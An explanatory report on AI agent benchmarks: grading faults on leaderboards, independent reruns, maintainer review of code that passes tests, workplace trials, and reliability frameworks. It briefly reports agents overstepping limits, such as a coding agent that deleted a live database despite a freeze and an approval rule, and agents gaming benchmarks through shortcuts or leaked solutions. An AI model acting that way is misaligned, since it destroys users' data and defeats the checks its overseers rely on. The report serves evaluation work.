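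But tau-bench grades a conversation only after it formally ends. The general harness often finished by sending the customer a last message, which didn't count as an ending. Only 51 percent of the general harness's runs reached the grader, compared with 98 percent for the specialised harness, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded all the runs by the same rules, the general harness's score rose to 43 percent and the gap between the two harnesses disappeared.

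The correction doesn't prove that the general harness performs the tasks equally well. Most of the harness's gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing, as Zhu and colleagues had found. On tasks that require a change, its score rose from 28 to 33 percent. In 23 of its runs, the agent had made the right change but HAL had recorded a failure.

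The doubled costs didn't affect every agent equally, so they changed which agents looked like good value. HAL listed a run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Both are plausible prices for 50 tasks, so a reader couldn't spot the error from the listed cost alone.

The misattributed actions are a problem for anyone who studies or trains on the records. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, but the record shows the complete correct sequence of actions. Someone checking these records for gaming might also blame the agent for something the grader did.

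Correct repairs to a benchmark can also change its ranking. Tau2-bench's maintainers announced an improvement to the grading of its banking tasks and warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. Applying the new grading to the 17 agents on the leaderboard moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Re-grading four older files of airline runs under new criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. A leaderboard that mixes results from before and after such a change doesn't rank agents by one standard.

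Liu reported the HAL faults in September 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added warnings to the leaderboard, but it still showed the original numbers in early November. Liu's first method for identifying graded runs missed 73 of them, so the audit's published figures replace the earlier ones.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common these faults are. Liu argues that they are probably widespread, because each arose from combining parts that made sense separately, and most leaderboards combine similar parts. The proposed safeguards would take little effort. Leaderboards could publish the share of runs that reached the grader, label each recorded action with whoever took it, and state which version of the grading software produced each score. Readers would have noticed the problem with the general harness immediately if its score had been reported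 as "30 percent, with 51 percent of runs graded".

### What independent reruns add

Most published scores come from the companies that made the models. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that 99 of the 100 scores on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were self-reported. A developer's score can be honest and still reflect a favourable harness, a generous time limit or the best of several runs. An independent rerun can reveal these advantages.

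CAIS tested several models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. It ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to see whether it could reproduce the reported scores. It also ran every model in Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line.

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
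| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

The developers' figures put GPT-5.4 about 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but when both models ran in the same plain harness, GPT-5.4 was 6 points behind. Most of the difference came from the harness, so figures from two developers are a poor basis for choosing between their models. OpenAI's figure may still be accurate, and a customer who uses Codex would get the benefit of its harness.

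The remaining differences in Codex, of up to 3.7 points, are harder to explain and could be due to chance. Liu mentions earlier research on coding agents in which changing the harness altered the results on as many tasks as running the same agent again. But all three models scored lower than OpenAI had reported, and CAIS had blocked access to existing solutions. If OpenAI had not, the models may have used those solutions to pass some tasks in its runs.

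Reruns can also help check a developer's description of a new model. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most intelligent model. Two independent testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, found no major advance overall, according to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French news report. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 61 points on a general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gained 2 points on the coding index while using about a third as many tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

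GPT-6 Astra's results on work tasks were mixed. It scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, but about 80 points lower on GDPval-AA. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 39 percent of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol on the GDPval tasks. ARC Prize, which is also independent of OpenAI, called GPT-6 Astra a step change because of its results on ARC-AGI-3. These findings don't contradict one another, or any particular figure from OpenAI, because the testers measured different things. A rerun confirms or corrects a specific score only if it uses the same tasks, harness and settings.

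An independent rerun also can't correct for problems that affect every run, such as broken tasks or contamination. If a model has memorised the answers, an independent laboratory will get the same high score as the developer. A rerun is more informative when the laboratory adds new tasks or, as CAIS did, closes off a shortcut.

Cost is a poor reason to rely on a single run by the developer, at least where programs do the grading. GPT-5.5's top result on ALE in June cost about $570 in model fees, so two more runs would have cost about $1,140. Claude Fable 5's run cost about $2,400. These sums are small compared with the cost of building such a benchmark or of choosing the wrong agent for a company.

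## From a score to reliance at work

An employer who reads that an agent completes 48 percent of a benchmark's tasks wants to know how the agent would perform on the firm's own work. The score is useful for this only if it has *predictive validity*, which means that it predicts how well agents later perform in use. Universities test the predictive validity of entrance exams by comparing applicants' marks with the grades they later earn. To do the same for agents, researchers would record the benchmark scores of about a dozen agents, give each agent a random share of the same work in several firms, and compare the scores with the errors, delays and complaints that followed.

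Nobody appears to have published such a study for GDPval, ALE, APEX-Agents or any other benchmark of professional work. Some indirect evidence exists, mostly about software and customer service, but much of it concerns older models that newer ones outperform.

### Whether rankings and scores carry over

A firm choosing between two agents only needs the one that scores higher on the benchmark to also do better at work. If the firm is deciding whether to use an agent at all, the score must also predict how well the agent will do the work, which is harder. Scores are less stable than rankings even within benchmarks. Across eight agent benchmarks, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that running only some of the tasks preserved the agents' ranking better than their absolute scores.

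*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes judging leaderboards by how well they predict agents' ranks on new tasks. It cites an industrial maintenance contest that drew 149 teams and had a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. Among 20 teams in the planning part, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69. Among 13 teams in the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. Even in planning, the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. A buyer who trusted the public planning leaderboard would probably have picked a good agent but overestimated how well it would perform on new tasks.

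The hidden evaluation was still a test, so the contest compares one test with another. *A/B Agent* (2026) comes closer to real use. It describes a system that proposes business strategies, which a company then tries on randomly chosen users. A language model rated the strategies, and the researchers compared its ratings with the live results. The correlation was 0.668 for the overall rating and 0.742 for correctness. The overall rating would rank a strategy that helped the business above one that hurt it about 87 percent of the time. This is encouraging for using models as judges, but the study compares strategies rather than agents and covers one kind of work.

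Rankings can also change because people adapt to the agent they have. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80 percent of short tasks and 40 percent of long ones, while agent B succeeds on 70 and 55 percent. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, B scores 62.5 percent and A scores 60. But if A's users learn to give it short tasks nine times out of ten, A succeeds 76 percent of the time and looks much better than B in a live comparison. Whether A is the better purchase depends on who does the long tasks that its users stopped giving it.

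### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

The most careful comparison of a benchmark with professional judgement is in programming. SWE-bench Verified grades code changes with hidden tests, but a change to an open-source project is useful only if a *maintainer*, one of the developers who run the project, agrees to merge it into the code.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by agents. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people.

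The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human changes, so their verdicts partly reflect taste or shifting standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

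METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68 percent figure. With 47 human changes, the true rate could plausibly be between 55 and 81 percent, so an unadjusted 34 percent could correspond to an adjusted rate of 42 to 62 percent. The gap is large enough to remain despite this uncertainty, but its size is less certain than the margins of error suggest.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. A firm can reduce the first kind by giving the agent its style guide. The others passed the tests despite being faulty, so a firm that relied on the tests alone would have put them into use.

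METR doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review. The maintainers worked without the project's automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when released.

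Records from public projects cover far more changes but are harder to interpret. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), projects accepted 64 percent of the changes proposed by OpenAI's Codex, 49 percent of those from an agent called Devin, and 35 percent of those from GitHub's agent. The best systems at the time scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but developers choose which jobs to give an agent, so the acceptance rates and benchmark scores describe different work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 92 percent of Codex's changes to documentation, and that most agents did worse on new features and bug fixes.

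Whether a project accepts a change also depends on who submits it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research from before today's agents in which projects merged 37 percent of changes from bots and 73 percent of those from people. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. A maintainer's approval is still better evidence than a passed test, but a firm would also want to know how the code held up months later.

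### Trials inside firms

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with 647 customer-service workers on its shopping site Taobao. Some workers supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, and the rest answered every customer themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the 680,676 chats in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. About 6 percent of the chats were simple enough for the agent.

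The agent cut the average length of those simple chats by 16.8 percent. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. A benchmark that measured only whether the agent solved the problem would not have shown this drop.

The workers could take over from the agent, either on their own initiative or when monitoring software raised an alarm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared each group of chats with similar ones that people had handled throughout:

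| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

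Workers could rescue a chat when the agent lacked an ability, but less easily when the customer was already angry. They also sent angry customers fewer messages, perhaps because they thought those chats couldn't be saved. But the software had grouped these chats by the customer's frustration, and the researchers couldn't match them with equally frustrated customers in the other group. The table therefore probably overstates the agent's harm in those chats. The overall fall of 0.41 points is more reliable because it comes from the random assignment.

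The agent also improved chats it did not handle. Workers who supervised it gave more attention to the harder enquiries they still handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. A benchmark that tests an agent by itself could not detect this improvement.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only three such randomised field experiments, all on relatively simple tasks. In one, customer-support workers became 15 percent more productive when a chatbot assisted them. That experiment tested assistance, which differs from handing a whole piece of work to an AI.

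Trials are also becoming harder to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) reports that when it tried to measure the effect again, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These were probably the developers AI helped most. METR believes the tools now speed developers up more than before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

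One firm has published benchmark scores alongside workplace records. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 programming jobs from Alibaba's shopping business. The best model met 78 percent of the weighted requirements on average but fully delivered only six jobs. The company used the results to improve its own harness, and three successive versions with the same model scored 59.4, 61.3 and 63.0.

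Between February and August, the median share of the agent's code that developers adopted each month rose from 65 to 86 percent, and the average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30 to 14 days. These changes can't all be credited to the benchmark, because no group of developers kept the old harness for comparison, and a gain of less than four points seems too small to halve delivery times. Developers may have learned to use the agent better, or given it easier work.

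### When an agent saves time

An agent can save time even if it often fails, provided that someone can spot the failures quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the saving for GDPval by assuming that an expert lets the model try, reviews the result, and does the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time to do the job and *w* the chance that the model succeeds, the expected time is

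*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Suppose a job takes an expert 7 hours, a review takes 1 hour, and the agent succeeds 48 percent of the time. If the agent's own time is negligible, the expected time is 1 + 0.52 × 7, or about 4.6 hours. The expert saves about a third of the 7 hours on average, even though the agent fails more than half the time.

The agent saves time whenever *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*. In the illustration, a success rate of 15 percent would be enough. Real reviews may take longer. GDPval's experts spent 109 minutes on average assessing a deliverable, and the jobs' authors estimated that the work itself took 404 minutes, so a model had to succeed more than about 27 percent of the time to save time. GPT-4o won 12.5 percent of its comparisons and would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 won 39 percent and would have made them 1.12 times as fast, although it produced its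 deliverables 90 times as fast as a person.

The expert could also ask the agent to try again. A second attempt lowers the expected time in the illustration to 1 + 0.52 × 1 + 0.52² × 7, or 3.4 hours, if failing the first time doesn't make the agent more likely to fail the second time. If the agent always fails again on the same jobs, the second attempt only adds another review, and the expected time rises to 5.2 hours.

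The calculation is unfair to the agent in some ways. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it omits the time people spend checking human work and the chance that the human work is bad. An expert could also repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But GDPval's graders could compare the model's deliverable with a professional's version, which a reviewer at work wouldn't have.

The most serious assumption is that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose the reviewer in the illustration misses a fifth of the bad deliverables. The expected time falls to 1 + 0.52 × 0.8 × 7, or 3.9 hours, because the expert no longer redoes the work that slipped through. A manager who looked only at the hours would see an improvement, but about 10 percent of all jobs would end with a bad deliverable in use. If each of these later took the firm more than about 30 hours to fix, the agent would save nothing.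 A fair comparison would also subtract the mistakes that experts make when they work alone.

### Why the worst failures matter most

The cost of using an agent may depend mainly on its few worst failures, but a win rate counts all failures equally. In GDPval, an expert's work on an average public task cost $361, and trying GPT-5 first would have saved about $55 of that. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic. If a model with the same rate loses half of its comparisons, 1.5 percent of all its deliverables are catastrophic. If reviewers catch four out of five of those, 0.3 percent get through. By this rough calculation, the saving would disappear once those failures cost more than about $18,000 each on average, which is plausible in medicine or law. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the saving leaves such costs out.

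Many dangerous situations never occur in a benchmark. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, argue that benchmarks sample from a narrower range of situations than agents meet in use, and that they omit rare but damaging events most often. In one of their examples, a coding agent deleted a live database with the records of more than a thousand users, despite a freeze on changes and instructions to get human approval first.

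Adding more ordinary tasks is an inefficient way to test for rare disasters. If a dangerous situation arises in one job in 1,000, a random sample of 220 tasks has only a 20 percent chance of including it. An agent would need to complete about 3,000 tasks without a disaster before a tester could be 95 percent confident that disasters happen less than once in 1,000 jobs.

Testers can instead create dangerous situations on purpose. Qi and colleagues give more weight to high-risk scenarios and test whether agents respect limits on what they may do. In a small trial, changes to one agent's safeguards reduced its violations from four to one in 24 scenarios. Such tests measure what an agent does when it could cause harm, but not how often it will be in that position. A firm can estimate that frequency from its own records and multiply it by the violation rate in the tests. Neither the tests nor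 the firm's records help with an event that nobody has thought of, so it is also sensible to deny the agent powers it doesn't need, such as permission to delete a database.

An agent can also cause harm on the way to a correct result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can earn a high score while behaving in damaging or dangerous ways that a check of the final result doesn't detect. For example, an agent might finish a report on time after emailing confidential figures to the wrong person.

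### What public bodies need to know

A government office has obligations that most benchmarks ignore. It must treat people equally, follow legal procedures and be able to account for its decisions. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on research about public administration to list what a benchmark should offer such an office:

- tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real procedure do;
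- realistic tasks and data;
- work that public bodies do, or that has the same legal constraints;
- figures for cost and fairness as well as for success.

The researchers used a language model to search more than 1,300 papers and found 518 that presented benchmarks of agents. None met every requirement. Only 20.7 percent reported costs, and 1.9 percent reported any measure of fairness. The model's judgments about whether tasks were linked often differed from the researchers' but were generally more lenient, so the search is unlikely to have missed many suitable benchmarks.

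An average score can hide unfairness. Suppose an agent that processes benefit claims is right 95 percent of the time. It could be right 97 percent of the time for applicants who write in their first language, if they make up 90 percent of the total, and only 77 percent of the time for the rest. A company might accept that average, but a public office would be failing applicants who have nowhere else to apply.

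These requirements are arguably too strict for an office that uses an agent to format documents, since it hardly needs a special benchmark for government. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general benchmarks can measure relevant abilities, and they treat their list as a guide to the strength of the evidence rather than a pass mark. An office can also measure fairness in its own trial, where it knows which groups it serves. The requirements are much easier to justify when an agent influences decisions about people's rights.

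### MLCommons' levels of reliability

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has proposed a ladder of tests designed to inform decisions about using agents. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, describe six levels, which an agent climbs separately for each task, such as booking flights:

| Level | What the agent must show |
|---|---|
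| R0, research grade | Research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task |
| R1, capable | It can do the task in ordinary circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within the work it is meant to do |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private information, gets consent for important actions and copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4, secure | It resists attacks and attempts to misuse it |
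| R5, reliable | It meets the remaining requirements, such as being predictable and explaining its actions |

This order saves effort, because there is no need to test how securely an agent does a job until it can do the job. MLCommons plans to build the tests for each level only when agents seem ready for it.

McGregor and colleagues distinguish *research benchmarks*, which scientists use to study or improve agents, from *product benchmarks*, which are meant to support decisions about using them. They say a low score on a research benchmark indicates that an agent isn't ready, but a high score doesn't prove that it is, because the agent may have exploited a flaw in the test. This rule is useful for a cautious buyer, although broken tasks and strict graders can also make a score too low.

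When MLCommons published the ladder in December 2025, the ladder had no tests above R0. MLCommons judged that agents weren't yet consistent enough at airline booking, retail orders or telephone support to justify building the next level. It thought running a simulated vending-machine business might be the first task to qualify. The proposal also doesn't set thresholds for most levels, and these will determine how much a label such as "capable" means.

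Even a finished ladder would only narrow the choice of products. McGregor and colleagues expect each organisation to test the few that remain against its own risks before using one.

### A firm's own trial

A firm can run such a test on its own work with existing methods. The following steps apply lessons from published benchmarks.

1. **Set the limits first.** Managers define the job, the errors they would count as serious and the highest rate they would accept. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to choose a limit that the agent meets. The limit also determines the size of the trial. To be 95 percent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 2 percent of jobs, a firm needs about 150 randomly chosen cases without one, or about 240 with only one. After 43 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

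2. **Choose the firm's own cases.** Staff draw a random sample of recent jobs, including awkward ones, and give the agent only what an employee would have had at the start. This is easy to get wrong. In 32 of the 43 jobs that Liu, Guan and colleagues used, the instructions included clarifications that the user had given later. The agents in the test therefore didn't have to discover what the user had failed to mention.

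3. **Have the firm's own experts judge the work.** They write down what an acceptable deliverable needs before they see the agent's version. Liu, Guan and colleagues had one group of employees check the criteria and another check the grades. They also tested their grader with work whose quality they knew. The accepted solutions from the original jobs scored 98 out of 100 on average, no code scored zero, and code with the expected names but nothing inside scored 4.

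4. **Use the agent under supervision.** If the results are good enough, the firm randomly assigns new jobs either to the agent with a reviewer or to staff working as usual. It records the total time, including corrections, and any errors or complaints that emerge later. Planting a few known errors among the deliverables would show how many the reviewers miss. At this stage the agent should have few permissions, and a person should approve anything that can't be undone.

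5. **Repeat the test after every update.** A new model or harness can improve the average and still fail at something the old one did well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a fixed set of cases to catch known faults before release, and monitoring in use to catch new ones. The firm should also keep some cases away from the people who adjust the agent. Otherwise they will gradually fit it to the test, as model developers can with a public benchmark.

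Measuring the results matters because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate the benefit.

A trial of this kind is expensive, and a small firm may not have 150 suitable cases or an expert to spare. It can reasonably do less when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, for example by having someone check every internal summary for a month. If a single mistake could ruin a client and the firm has too few cases to test the agent, it has good reason to keep a person checking every deliverable.
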